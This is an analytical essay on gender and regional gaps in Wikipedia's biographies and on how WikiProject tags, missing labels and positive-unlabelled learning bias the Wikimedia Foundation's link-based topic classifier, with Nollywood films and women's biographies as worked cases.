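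Discussions that ended in deletion took longer for women, even after Huq and Ciampaglia allowed for the number of participants and messages. Editors deleted 45.9 per cent of the nominated women's biographies and 52.4 per cent of the men's. About 20 per cent of the women's biographies that editors merged or redirected went to an article about a man, while fewer than 2 per cent of the men's went to an article about a woman. Randomly shuffling the destinations could not reproduce this difference, so the larger number of articles about men does not explain it.

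Neither Tripodi nor Huq and Ciampaglia adjusted for occupation. If editors rarely nominate articles about professional footballers, the many male footballers would lower the men's nomination rate even if editors treated women and men in the same occupation alike. The 26 per cent difference could therefore overstate the effect of gender.

Research on academics avoids part of this problem but gives mixed results. The Signpost described a study that scored the online presence of 843 academics whose biographies were nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Huq and Ciampaglia report that women with a strong presence were more likely to lose their article because editors thought it was "too soon" for one, while men were not. But Tripodi cites an earlier analysis of about 6,300 deletion discussions that found women academics were no more likely than men to lose their articles.

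Deletion explains very little of the overall gap. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, editors deleted 2.4 per cent of women's biographies and 2.0 per cent of men's through deletion discussions. Equal rates would have saved about 1,700 biographies of women and raised their share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The data omit faster kinds of deletion and many deleted biographies whose subjects have no Wikidata record, but even ten times as many losses would account for less than one percentage point.

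Tripodi connects deletions to a fall in women's share of biographies from 17.90 to 17.53 per cent in one week of February 2018. Deletions could explain the fall only if English Wikipedia had lost nearly 7,000 biographies of women that week, more than editors nominated for deletion in the 38 months she studied. A change in Wikidata's records is a more likely cause.

Deletion nominations may do more harm by burdening editors than by removing articles. Editors who defend articles have less time to write new ones. Tripodi attended 15 events where volunteers wrote about women, and interviewed 33 participants and other editors. They described watching new articles in case someone nominated them for deletion, and some avoided deletion discussions because they found them hostile. One prominent member of Women in Red preferred to write about dead women because she thought they would attract less notice.

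### What the articles say

Differences in occupation also distort comparisons of text. Words such as "League" and "season" appear more often in men's biographies mainly because more of them are about athletes. To separate gender from occupation, *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022) paired each article about a woman with one about a similar man.

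They used the categories at the foot of English articles about living people. Two people who share a rare category, such as "American short story writers", are a better match than two who share only "Living people", so rare categories counted for more. The researchers also corrected for the number of categories on each article and discarded poor matches. This left 64,828 pairs, with these averages:

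| | Women | Matched men |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 669 | 792 |
| Number of edits | 126 | 147 |
| Age in months | 111 | 129 |
| Language editions | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Field and colleagues suggest that more attention from editors could narrow the difference in quality. But the women's articles are newer. Dividing the average number of edits by the average age gives 1.14 edits a month for both women and men, so editors seem to edit both at the same pace. Age may explain some of the difference in length too.

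Earlier researchers had found that women's articles were longer than men's, as Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar did for biologists. Field and colleagues excluded very short articles and matched people by occupation, which may explain why their result differed. The matching also removed most sports vocabulary from the list of typical words, after which "wife" stood out in men's articles, and "husband" and "female" in women's.

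In biographies of 127 non-binary people, the personal life section often discussed their gender identity and took up 8.5 per cent of the article on average, compared with 2.7 per cent for matched men. For 134 transgender women, the average was 7.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for matched men.

### Links between biographies

A reader is more likely to reach a woman's biography if other articles link to it. *Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia* (Krivaa and Coscia, 2024) mapped the links among 9,540 biographies of people from the period 1750 to 1950 who all had articles in several languages. The network included 8,177 men and 1,363 women.

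They excluded links that appeared only outside the main text, such as in a summary box. If gender had had no effect on the remaining links, 12.3 per cent would have gone from articles about men to articles about women, and the same share in the other direction. The actual shares were 6.2 and 9.8 per cent respectively. Articles about women therefore link to men more often than articles about men link to women.

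Krivaa and Coscia also looked for signs that women needed stronger connections to get an article. They measured the strength of a link by how often one person's article named the other person, then calculated how likely that many mentions would be by chance, given how often that article named anyone and how often other articles named the same person. When they kept only the strongest links, 52 per cent of the women still had at least one, compared with 40 per cent of the men. They infer that editors set a higher bar for women.

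To test this, Krivaa and Coscia used the campaigns to write about women that Wikipedia's editors hold every March. If the bar was lower during these campaigns, biographies of women added in March should have been more similar to those of men. The difference between the sexes was 5.5 percentage points for biographies created in March and 12.3 points for the rest of the year, which supports their interpretation. The difference also disappeared for biographies added since 2020, though they point out that editors may have run out of well-connected men from that period.

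Strong links can also come from how an article is written. An article that names a woman's husband in every paragraph has a strong link to him, whether or not she needed the connection to get an article. The results therefore reflect both whom editors chose to include and how they wrote about them.

The link-based topic model uses only an article's outgoing links, and women's and men's biographies differ less in these than in incoming links. On average, women's articles had 18.9 links to other biographies in the network, and men's had 20.3. Women's articles had an average of 17.0 incoming links, and men's had 20.6.

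### Women from countries with few articles

The evidence that the gap has closed for some professions is mainly about American biologists, German professors and economists who publish in leading journals. It does not show whether editors are as likely to write about a Tunisian woman as about a Tunisian man with a similar career.

The overall share of women can rise while the share of women from countries with few biographies falls. Suppose an edition has 900 biographies of Norwegians and 100 of Nigerians, and a fifth of each group are women. If editors add 50 Norwegian women, the women's share rises from 20 to 23.8 per cent, but Nigerian women fall from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent of all biographies. Only a count by gender and nationality together would show this.

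To count biographies by gender and country, researchers need each person's gender and citizenship. In 2019, Zhang and Terveen found that 54 per cent of Wikidata's records about people lacked at least one of gender, occupation, birth date and citizenship. If editors record citizenship less often for women from poorly covered countries, the count will understate the number of those women.

Researchers cannot simply add the gap for gender to the gap for origin. Field and colleagues found that women's articles existed in fewer languages than those of matched men, and African Americans' articles in fewer than those of other Americans. Yet African American women's articles existed in more languages than those of comparable American men from outside the minority groups studied, though in fewer than those of comparable women. No similar comparison is available for Tunisian or Nigerian women.

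Tripodi noticed that editors routinely nominated articles on Gambian footballers for deletion despite the players' wide coverage in international newspapers, so men may also be at a disadvantage because of where they come from. In May 2018, someone nominated the article on Akkai Padmashali, a transgender activist who holds the second-highest civilian honour of the Indian state of Karnataka. The administrator kept the article and called the nomination a clear abuse of the process. These few cases show that the problem occurs but can't establish how common it is.

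The count also depends on language, because people are more likely to have articles in the languages of their own background, as Field and colleagues found for several American minorities. A Tunisian novelist may therefore have an article in Arabic or French but none in English, in which case the figure of 20.34 per cent would not include her.

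## How editors' tags become training labels

Every label the topic model learns from starts as a tag on English Wikipedia, so a subject with no article there, such as a Tunisian novelist with articles in Arabic and French, gets no label. The labels can also be skewed when an English article lacks the right tag or when the topic list has no good place for the tag.

### One novel's tags

Editors tag an article by adding a WikiProject's banner to its talk page. In October 2019, the talk page for Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* had banners from six WikiProjects: Objectivism (Rand's philosophy), Novels, Philosophy, Libertarianism, Politics and Trains. The novel's full record appears in *Improve drafttopic training data pipeline*, an entry on the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker from when developers still used an earlier topic list.

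A program collects the banners and looks up each WikiProject in the mapping table. For *Atlas Shrugged* it found four topics: Philosophy and religion, Language and literature, Politics and government, and Transportation. Transportation came from the Trains banner. The heroine runs a railway, so train enthusiasts had a reason to tag the novel, but someone looking for articles about transport probably wouldn't expect to find it.

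Wikidata lists the novel as Q374098, with articles in 34 language editions besides English, and all get the same four topics. The French *La Grève* and the Polish *Atlas zbuntowany* count as articles about transportation because of a banner on an English talk page. Each version is a separate training example with its own links but the same labels, so one English banner can affect 35 examples. The Wikimedia Foundation used the same method to label articles for its Arabic, Czech and Korean text-based models, according to its *Create labeled data for topic models in ar, cs, kowiki*.

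### Subjects without an English article

In December 2020, Johnson and colleagues ran this process on all of English Wikipedia. It labelled 5,970,598 English articles, or 96 per cent of them. They used Wikidata to extend the labels to 30,581,076 articles across all language editions, or 55 per cent of the total.

Only about 30 per cent of the 20.1 million subjects with Wikipedia articles had a label. This is much lower than the share of articles with a label, because labelled subjects had an average of 5.1 articles each and the others about 1.8. Nearly all of the 14.1 million unlabelled subjects had no label because they had no English article. English Wikipedia had only about 250,000 articles without a label, which account for fewer than one in fifty of the unlabelled subjects.

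These unlabelled subjects include people, books and institutions that are well known only to speakers of other languages. Many others are no great loss. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 5.5 million articles, most of which a bot had written about species and places. The topic model can still use the links in an unlabelled article to assign it topics, but it cannot train on that article, so it learns about Tunisian literature from the Tunisian writers who have articles in English.

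The mix of languages in the training data makes this dependence easy to miss. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's model card, only 17.9 per cent of the examples are English articles, followed by French at 4.4 per cent and German at 3.7 per cent. But every example, whatever its language, is about a subject that English Wikipedia also covers. The articles held back for testing come from the same pool, so the published precision and recall don't directly measure how well the model handles subjects without an English article. People who checked the model by hand did see some articles on such subjects.

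Subjects with articles in many languages also have more influence on training, because each language's article is a separate example. A subject with only an English article supplies one example, while *Atlas Shrugged* can supply 35. If the training data followed the pattern in Field and colleagues' matched pairs, a woman's biography would supply about 11 per cent fewer examples than a similar man's.

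Topics also vary widely in size. Biography had nearly 1.9 million English articles, but half of the topics had fewer than about 100,000. Johnson and colleagues' test set, which covers all language editions, had 783,307 articles labelled Europe and 71,004 labelled Africa. Video Games had 16,301, more than Western, Southern or Central Africa. These counts reflect both the coverage gap and differences in tagging, so they can't show how much each contributes.

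### Articles without the right tag

The 96 per cent figure counts articles with at least one topic, even if other topics that fit are missing. Suppose an article about an actress in Lagos has banners from the WikiProjects for biography and Nigeria but none for film. It counts as labelled, with the topics Biography and Western Africa, but training treats it as an example of an article that does not belong under Films. The data do not distinguish a topic that editors rejected from one that nobody got round to adding.

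The Wikimedia Foundation's model card describes such a case in Nollywood, Nigeria's film industry. Most articles about its actors have no film label, so the model has lower recall for Nigerian films and actors than for Hollywood ones. The films are affected too because their articles tend to link to the same people, places and companies as the actors' articles. If the model has seen many articles with such links and no film label, it learns that these links are poor evidence of a film.

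The usual test doesn't reveal the loss, because it treats untagged articles as outside the topic. Johnson and colleagues measured a recall of 0.81 for Films in 2020, but that figure leaves out every article on a Nollywood actor that lacks a film label. The foundation therefore warns that the model's true precision is probably higher than its test results suggest, and its true recall probably lower. It gives no separate figures for Nigerian films, so readers can't tell from the warning how large the error is for them.

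Writing more articles about Nollywood would narrow the coverage gap, but if those articles had no film tags, they would add to the examples that train the model not to label Nigerian films as films. English Wikipedia has a separate project for African film and television, WikiProject AfroCreatives, whose articles make up 0.11 per cent of the encyclopedia. Its banners can correct the film labels only if the mapping table assigns them to Films.

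Tag gaps like this one are likely wherever a topic depends on a single WikiProject. To find out how many topics do, Isaac Johnson removed each WikiProject from the data in turn and checked which topics its articles would keep. He reported in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Clean up History and Society.Society in the topic taxonomy* that every article from the project on British parliamentary constituencies would still count as politics because of other projects' tags. But only 13 per cent of the articles from WikiProject Biography would still count as biographies. For WikiProject Lepidoptera, which covers butterflies and moths, the most common remaining topic was science in general, which only 5.1 per cent of the articles would have. If that project's editors stopped tagging, new articles about moths would mostly have no label.

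Johnson noted in 2019 that a state's WikiProject may tag famous people born there, though most readers would not think of their articles as being about geography. A region with active local projects can therefore gain labels for its musicians and scientists as well as its towns. Without such a project, an equally well-known musician may have only the Biography label.

### Where the topics came from

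The 64 topics come from a directory that helps editors of English Wikipedia find a WikiProject to join. Asthana and Halfaker published a machine-readable version in 2017, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Nobody had designed the directory for sorting articles, and using it that way produced some odd results. Because of one broken link, the program filed every city and country in North and South America under "Cities of the United States". WikiProject Commonwealth, which covers Britain and its former colonies, grouped together countries from several continents. WikiProject Women scientists appeared under language and literature but not under science.

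Halfaker found the directory messier than he had expected, and he and his colleagues rebuilt the topic list by hand. The new version had 25 more topics, and developers had to decide where each WikiProject belonged. WikiProject Igbo, about one of Nigeria's largest peoples, and WikiProject Berbers, about the indigenous peoples of North Africa, were both under Society. Johnson proposed moving them to Western Africa and Northern Africa. Until someone made that change, an editor could correctly tag an article about Igbo history without giving it a regional label.

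Other projects had no obvious place. WikiProject Arab world covers countries in both Asia and Africa, which the topic list treats as separate regions. Johnson suggested West Asia, but noted that a single topic for the Middle East and North Africa would probably make more sense. Under his suggestion, an article about Tunisia whose only regional tag came from that project would count as West Asian. He kept WikiProject African diaspora under Society, although his analysis showed that most of its articles were about people in North America. He also warned that he might have put some peoples in the wrong region and wanted someone who knew those regions to check. The developers updated the table, but retraining the models already in use was largely on hold, so those models continued to use the old table.

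A topic can be skewed even when its name sounds neutral. After people checking the models in 2020 found that Education performed poorly, Johnson reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the WikiProjects behind it had a "strong US bias". A Vietnamese tester complained that more than half of the results for Entertainment were about professional wrestling. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *Newcomer tasks*, the developers traced this to the WikiProjects grouped under that topic and to English Wikipedia's extensive coverage of wrestlers. The tester wondered whether Vietnamese Wikipedia had more articles about wrestlers than about other entertainers, and the results could not rule that out.

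The model card says that the list probably reflects English Wikipedia's interests, and that other language editions would make different distinctions. An Arabic-speaking editor, for example, might want a topic for Islamic law or for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. Even perfect banners on every relevant article would not fix this part of the skew, because the model cannot predict a topic that is not on the list.

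### A mapping table from 2020

WikiProjects split, merge and change their names, but the mapping table has not kept up since developers built the current version in 2020. When Johnson reviewed it in 2024, he found that WikiProject Climate Change was missing. He thought it had probably been a group within WikiProject Environment when the table was made and had split off later. Adding the new project's banner to an article therefore had no effect on its labels, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. An article with only that banner could not get the right topic, though an additional Environment banner could still supply it.

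Retraining on newer tags does not solve this problem by itself, because the model can learn only from tags listed in the table. In autumn 2024 an editor complained to Isaac Johnson that the article on the European Green Deal, the European Union's climate programme, had no environmental topic. The missing project may have contributed, but nobody traced the cause. The article scored low for sustainability in a prototype with a revised topic list, and Johnson hoped to raise the score with better training data.

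### What the Women label contains

The Wikimedia Foundation once described the Women topic as meaning that "the biography is about a woman". The label also covers articles that are not biographies, because WikiProjects about women tag those too. Halfaker gave the example of "Women in science", which he thought had probably received its label from WikiProject Women scientists.

In February 2020, Marshall Miller of the foundation noticed that articles about women's organisations often scored highly for Women in the text-based model. So did articles about common female names, such as Emily, and one about a time zone, UTC−08:30. The way editors tag articles would explain the high scores for women's organisations. The time zone's score was probably a model error, since no project about women has an obvious reason to tag that article.

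The developers disagreed about whether this was a problem. Halfaker thought someone interested in women scientists might well want to read "Women in science", so he objected only to putting the topic under Biography. Miller suggested renaming it "Women biographies and organizations". Johnson doubted that the model should predict the topic at all, because he didn't see how it could become accurate enough without explicit information about gender. In his own experiments, he assigned the topic only when Wikidata recorded a matching gender. But he was more comfortable with using the topic to make sure the articles suggested to editors were not only about men.

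Miller also asked what share of the articles with high scores for Women were biographies. Johnson replied that checking a few hundred articles would be enough, and that Wikidata would make this simple. The exchange appears in a follow-up task that Halfaker opened, but the developers recorded no result there before they prioritized building more topic models.

Selecting only articles labelled both Women and Biography does not exclude the general articles. A tag from WikiProject Women scientists produces both labels, so a general article such as "Women in science" can have both.

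This makes the labels a poor way to measure the gender gap. In Johnson and colleagues' test data, 113,835 articles had the Women label and 677,093 had the Biography label. The first number is 16.8 per cent of the second, but that is an unreliable estimate of the share of biographies that are about women. The Women count includes articles about organisations and general subjects, which raises the figure, and omits women's biographies without a banner from a women's project, which lowers it. These errors could nearly cancel out or leave the figure several points too high or too low, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine which.

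### Why the developers chose tags

Johnson and colleagues had good reasons to build on WikiProject tags. The table that turns tags into topics is public, so anyone can trace a label back to the banner that produced it. Editors can also correct mistakes by adding a banner or proposing a change to the table. The researchers considered predicting topics from Wikidata facts instead, but that would give every language version of an article the same topics, whatever its editors wrote. Because their model uses an article's links, editors can change the article's topics in their own language by changing its links.

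They also pointed out that a person usually decides what to do with the model's suggestions, so the model can be useful without being perfect. This argument is reasonable for wrongly assigned topics, which an editor can see and ignore, but weaker for missed topics, which the editor never sees.

The case for transparency has held up well. Johnson could explain the poor results for Education by reading a list of WikiProjects, and the model card can list Nollywood as a problem because the missing tags are visible. Outsiders would have had much more trouble finding either fault if the foundation had bought its labels from a company that did not disclose how it made them.

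Correction has worked less well. Adding a link can change an article's topics as soon as the model scores it again, but adding a banner has no effect until the model is retrained. A film banner added to a Nollywood actor's talk page in 2023 has not affected a model last trained in November 2022. Even after retraining, one corrected label among millions makes little difference, so editors would have to tag a large share of Nigeria's actors. WikiProject Women lists tagging among the jobs volunteers can do, but it takes time, and the subjects with the largest gaps in tagging are likely to have the fewest editors to spare.

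Editors of other language editions have even less influence. Someone who writes about Tunisian novelists in Arabic cannot add a label by tagging the Arabic talk page, and changing the topic list means persuading the developers who maintain it. Johnson recognised this in 2020 and asked colleagues to help give Wikipedia's editors more say over the list. The foundation has since held focus groups on a revised version.

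The Arabic, French, Hungarian and Turkish editions record some WikiProject tags as English does, and Johnson and colleagues suggested using those tags to label articles that have no English counterpart. In 2024 Johnson concluded that this would make little difference for the planned new model, because most of the additional tags were about places and people, which that model would not learn from tags. But the model in use still learns to predict the topics Northern Africa and Women from English tags, so tags about places and people from other editions could supply some of the labels that would improve it most.

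## How the classifier loses articles from under-tagged groups

Training the link-based topic model treats untagged film articles as if they were not about films. Missing tags therefore lower the model's scores for a country's film articles, including the tagged ones. How many of these articles drop out of the topic depends on how many tags are missing and whether the links distinguish that country's film articles from better-tagged ones.

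### From links to scores

The model looks up a *vector*, here a list of 50 numbers, for each link's Wikidata identifier, such as Q96 for Mexico. It then averages these vectors into one for the whole article. The order of the links and the words around them don't affect the result.

Each of the 64 topics has 50 weights of its own. The model multiplies the article's 50 numbers by the topic's weights and adds up the results. A method called *logistic regression* turns that sum, *z*, into a score:

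score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, so at the default threshold the model assigns every topic with a positive sum. Johnson and colleagues describe a separate yes-or-no regression for each topic. The Wikimedia Foundation's model card calls this step "multinomial" logistic regression, which usually means the scores add up to 1. But the card's example fits separate regressions, since the four scores it lists for Frida Kahlo already add up to 2.13.

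Training adjusts the vectors and weights together, pushing an article's scores towards 1 for the topics in its labels and towards 0 for all others. The November 2022 version has vectors for 4,535,915 identifiers and went through the training data twice. Its developers did not start with ready-made vectors, so a link's vector depends only on the labelled articles in the training data.

Before the last step, the model only averages, multiplies and adds, so an article's *z* for a topic is the average of the values that each of its links would produce alone. Each link has a fixed value that counts for or against the topic. One link can change a short article's topics, but it makes little difference in a long one.

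### Frida Kahlo and the Women topic

The model card lists six links from the opening of the English article on Kahlo: self-portrait, Mexico, culture of Mexico, naïve art, folk art and postcolonialism. None of them is specifically about women. The same passage refers to Kahlo as "she" and "her", but the model does not use those words.

Reversing the formula gives the average pull of all the article's links for each topic:

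| Topic | Score | Average pull (*z*) | Assigned at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.863 | 1.84 | Yes |
| North America | 0.516 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Visual Arts | 0.477 | −0.09 | No |
| Women | 0.275 | −0.97 | No |

Visual Arts just misses the threshold, but Women is far below it. If the article had 100 links, editors would need to add 17 links to women artists, each with a pull of 6 towards Women, to bring the article into that topic. If it had ten links and the same average, two would be enough.

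Kahlo's links probably indicate her country and profession more clearly than her gender. If 30 per cent of the biographies with links like hers were about women, and editors had tagged all of those women's biographies, an accurate model would still give every biography in the group a score of about 0.3. Missing tags would lower the score further. Her score alone is not enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

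In Johnson and colleagues' test, the model missed 58 per cent of the articles labelled Women. This figure is more useful for judging how often the model misses women than the example of one painter.

### How missing tags lower a score

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *learning from positive and unlabelled data*. The labels identify some members of a group, and the unlabelled examples are a mixture of members and non-members. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have the disease. Bekker and Davis call it naive to assume that every unlabelled example is a non-member, though they note that this is common in practice. The topic model's training relies on this assumption.

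Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what happens to the scores. Let *c* be the share of a topic's true members that editors have tagged. Suppose that editors never tag a non-member and that every member is equally likely to have a tag, whatever its links. Then, for an article with a given set of links,

chance that it has a tag = *c* × chance that it belongs.

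The tags are the model's only training labels, so its score estimates the left side of this equation. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls a classifier trained this way naive because it estimates the chance of a label when the goal is the chance of membership. The chance of membership cannot exceed 1, so no score should exceed *c*. If editors have tagged 40 per cent of a topic's members, an article that certainly belongs gets a score of about 0.4 and misses the threshold.

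Articles can be lost even when editors have tagged most of the group. To score above 0.5, an article's true chance of belonging must be greater than 0.5 divided by *c*:

| Share of members tagged (*c*) | Highest possible score | Chance of belonging needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | None can pass |

Elkan and Noto's solution is to lower the threshold to half of *c*. They tested it on a protein database that is incomplete in much the same way as a WikiProject's tags. The database supplied 2,453 labelled records. Among 4,906 unlabelled records, the researchers had already found by hand another 348 that belonged with the labelled ones, so *c* was 0.876. The corrected classifier was right 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 96.0 per cent for one trained on the true labels. This was a fairly easy case because so few labels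 were missing, but in a simulation where only 20 per cent of members had labels, the corrected classifier still drew nearly the same boundary as one trained on complete data.

### American and Nigerian films

The correction is harder when the share of tagged articles differs between groups. As an invented example, suppose Wikipedia has 10,000 articles about American films, of which editors have tagged 90 per cent, and 1,000 about Nigerian films, of which they have tagged 40 per cent. Suppose also that the links in a film article always show that it is about a film.

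If the links also reveal the country, the model can learn a different score for each group. American films score about 0.9 and all pass. Nigerian films score about 0.4 and all fail, including the 400 with tags:

| | Articles | Tagged | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American films | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Nigerian films | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 11,000 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

If the model cannot infer a film's country from its links, it can only learn the overall share of films with tags, 9,400 out of 11,000, or 0.85. Every film scores about 0.85 and passes. The many tags on American films make up for the missing ones on Nigerian films, but only because the model cannot tell the two groups apart.

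The topic model can partly distinguish Nigerian films from American ones, because it uses the same vectors to predict regional topics such as Western Africa. But it has only one weighted sum for each topic, which limits how precisely it can treat Nigerian films as a special case, so its behaviour probably falls between the two extremes. Suppose half of the Nigerian films link mainly to Nigerian actors and directors, and the other half have links much like those of American films. The first half would still score 0.4, while the second half would score about 0.88, like the American films. The model would miss the films with the most local links, which are probably the ones someone interested in Nigerian cinema would most want to find.

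Lowering the threshold for all articles would help, but it would not treat the two countries equally. At a threshold of 0.35, an American article would need a 39 per cent chance of being about a film, while a Nigerian one would need 88 per cent. Sorting articles by score has the same flaw. An American article with a 50 per cent chance of being about a film scores 0.45, which puts it above a Nigerian article that is certainly about one.

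The same arithmetic applies to countries within a region. If editors had tagged 80 per cent of the articles about Morocco and 40 per cent of those about Libya, the Northern Africa topic could consist almost entirely of Moroccan articles. That could explain the all-Moroccan sample from the 2020 test. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, someone checking the French results in the same test found only articles about South Africa in the Southern Africa topic. A coverage gap could also explain either result.

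Bekker and Davis explain that a small number of tags can mean either that a group is small or that few of its articles are tagged, and the tags alone cannot show which. Four hundred tagged Nigerian films could be all the Nigerian films on Wikipedia or two-fifths of them. Elkan and Noto estimate *c* from the average score of tagged articles kept out of training, which would correctly give 0.4 for the Nigerian films. This works only if the links leave no doubt that the articles belong to the group. Otherwise, a low average could also come from uninformative links, as it may for women's biographies.

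### Why the test results look better than they should

Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned 8 per cent of the labelled subjects to the test set. They kept all the language versions of a subject together, so the model could not train on the English article about a film and then be tested on the French one. This was good practice, but it could not correct for missing tags, because about the same share of Nigerian films would lack tags in a random sample as in the training data.

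If the film example were a test set, the model's measured recall would be 95.7 per cent, because it found 9,000 of the 9,400 tagged films. Its true recall is only 90.9 per cent, since there were 11,000 films in all and it found 10,000 of them. Measured precision would be too low, at 90 per cent, because the 1,000 untagged American films it found would count as mistakes, even though every article the model assigned to the topic was about a film.

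Worse tagging can even raise measured recall. If editors had tagged only 100 of the Nigerian films, measured recall would rise to 9,000 out of 9,100, or 98.9 per cent, because the test would leave out most of the films that the model misses. True recall would stay at 90.9 per cent.

Bekker and Davis point out that measured recall is accurate when every member of a topic is equally likely to have a tag. In the example, this is true within each country but not for the two combined. Measuring recall separately for each country would therefore give correct results, 9,000 out of 9,000 for American films and 0 out of 400 for Nigerian ones. Johnson and colleagues published results for each topic, which do not separate countries.

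### When tagging is not random

Even within one country, editors probably don't tag films at random. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that most data of this kind has a selection bias, for example because people label the most obvious cases. On Wikipedia, editors are likely to tag well-known films before obscure ones.

This would let some Nigerian films pass. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 are well known, and editors have tagged 240 of those and 160 of the 700 obscure ones, still 400 in total. If the links distinguish the two groups, the well-known films score about 0.8 and pass, while the obscure ones score about 0.23 and fail. True recall for Nigerian films is then 30 per cent instead of zero. But measured recall counts only the tagged films, so it is 240 out of 400, or 60 per cent. Even a separate test for Nigeria would therefore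 show twice the true recall.

Correcting for this bias requires knowing something about how editors choose what to tag. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes two existing approaches. One estimates each member's chance of having a label, and the other relies on overly restrictive assumptions. The paper proposes a more general assumption. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for possible bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the labels had been chosen. Those results are encouraging, but they come from other data and do not show how many Nigerian films such a correction would recover.

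The film example is simpler than Wikipedia in other ways. Editors sometimes tag articles with a topic that a reader would not expect, such as *Atlas Shrugged* with transportation. The formula is also exact only if the scores match real frequencies, so that 40 per cent of the articles with a score of 0.4 have tags. Elkan and Noto note that logistic regression usually comes close to this, but the topic model's scores may be less accurate because it also has to learn millions of vectors, many from a few dozen links.

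In practice, the classifier would not lose all of a group's articles as soon as fewer than half of them were tagged. The foundation's warning about Nollywood is consistent with this mechanism, but nobody can say how closely the real case matches the example without knowing how many articles on Nigerian films lack tags.

### Articles with few links

The model can also miss an article that has few links, even when editors have tagged every similar one. The Wikimedia Foundation warns that for such articles, precision generally stays high but recall drops. In December 2020, 22 per cent of all articles had fewer than ten links. The Foundation adds that link counts vary by language edition, world region and article age, so the losses are unlikely to be spread evenly.

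A coverage gap can reduce the number of links available to the model, because Johnson and colleagues counted a link only if it led to an existing article in the same language edition. If an article on a Tunisian novelist names her publisher, her teacher and a prize she won, but none of them has an article in that edition, the model can't use those names.

Some links to existing articles have no effect either. To keep the model small, its developers gave no vector to any identifier that appeared fewer than 20 times. In the December 2020 data, articles linked to 18,037,708 different subjects, and the model kept 4,145,064 of them, or 23 per cent.

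The share of links lost is much smaller. Each of the 13.9 million dropped subjects had at most 19 links in the training data, so together they had at most 264 million. If the training articles had the average of 56 links, that is at most 17 per cent of their links, and the true figure is probably far lower because many subjects have only one or two. Johnson and colleagues also tried minimums of 5 and 10 while varying other settings, and a combined measure of precision and recall changed by only about 1 per cent. That overall result could hide a larger loss among articles that link mostly to little-known subjects.

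Subjects that English Wikipedia covers poorly are probably more likely to fall below the minimum. The count appears to include only training articles, and it treats each language version separately. A subject could reach 20 through a single article whose versions in 20 languages all link to it. But 50 Arabic articles could link to a Tunisian publisher without adding to its count if they had no English counterparts, and therefore no labels.

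Suppose the article on the Tunisian novelist has ten links. Six lead to Tunisian subjects, each with a pull of 3 towards Northern Africa, and four lead to general subjects such as "novel", each with a pull of 3 away from it. The average pull is 0.6, and the score is 0.65. If four of the Tunisian subjects have no article, or too few links to have a vector, the average falls to −1 and the score to 0.27. These numbers are also invented, but they show how an article can lose its region when the model has no vectors for its most local links.

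Weak links and missing tags can together exclude an article that would pass with either problem alone. If an article's links give it a 70 per cent chance of belonging to a topic, and editors have tagged only 60 per cent of the topic's members, it would score 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and fail. It would pass with a score of 0.7 if editors had tagged every member, or with 0.6 if it certainly belonged.

To deal with missing links, Johnson and colleagues pointed to a tool that suggests links for new editors to add, and to a program by Piccardi and West that infers missing links from an article's text. That program covered 28 languages but needed separate text processing for each. Neither approach helps if the new links lead to subjects without a vector. Linking the novelist's article to Tunis would raise its score for Northern Africa, but linking it to her little-known publisher might have no effect until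 the model is retrained.

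## How a classifier and its uses can widen the gap

A model trained on skewed tags can preserve, reduce or increase the skew. Comparing a group's share of all articles, of labelled articles and of the model's predictions shows which has happened. In the invented film example, Nigerian films are 1,000 of the 11,000 film articles (9.1 per cent) and 400 of the 9,400 with a film tag (4.3 per cent). If links always reveal a film's country, none of the 10,000 films that the model finds is Nigerian. Editors' tagging causes the fall from 9.1 to 4.3 per cent, which a model that copied every tag perfectly would inherit. The amplification is only the further fall from 4.3 per cent to zero.

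### How unequal recall changes a group's share

Suppose that every article the model assigns to a topic really belongs there. Then

ratio of two groups in the predictions = their ratio among the articles × the ratio of their recalls.

Women are the subjects of 20.34 per cent of English Wikipedia's biographies, or about 0.255 biographies of women for each biography of a man. If a classifier found 60 per cent of the women's biographies and 80 per cent of the men's (invented figures), the ratio would fall to 0.255 × 0.75 = 0.19, and women would make up 16.1 per cent of the biographies found. Recalls of 30 and 40 per cent would give the same result, because the ratio between them is the same. A classifier that found only 30 per cent of each group's biographies would perform poorly but leave the women's share at 20.34 per cent.

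In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this rule and observed its effect in a real classifier. They collected 397,340 short biographies from the web and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used the words in each biography correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, so women were only 11.6 per cent of those it identified correctly. Across occupations, recall tended to be lower for whichever gender was in the minority.

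Another of their programs worked much like the topic model, averaging word vectors and applying logistic regression. Deleting first names and words such as "she" narrowed the gaps in recall but didn't close them, because other words still carried information about gender. The topic model doesn't use pronouns, but links to a women's league or prize could also carry that information.

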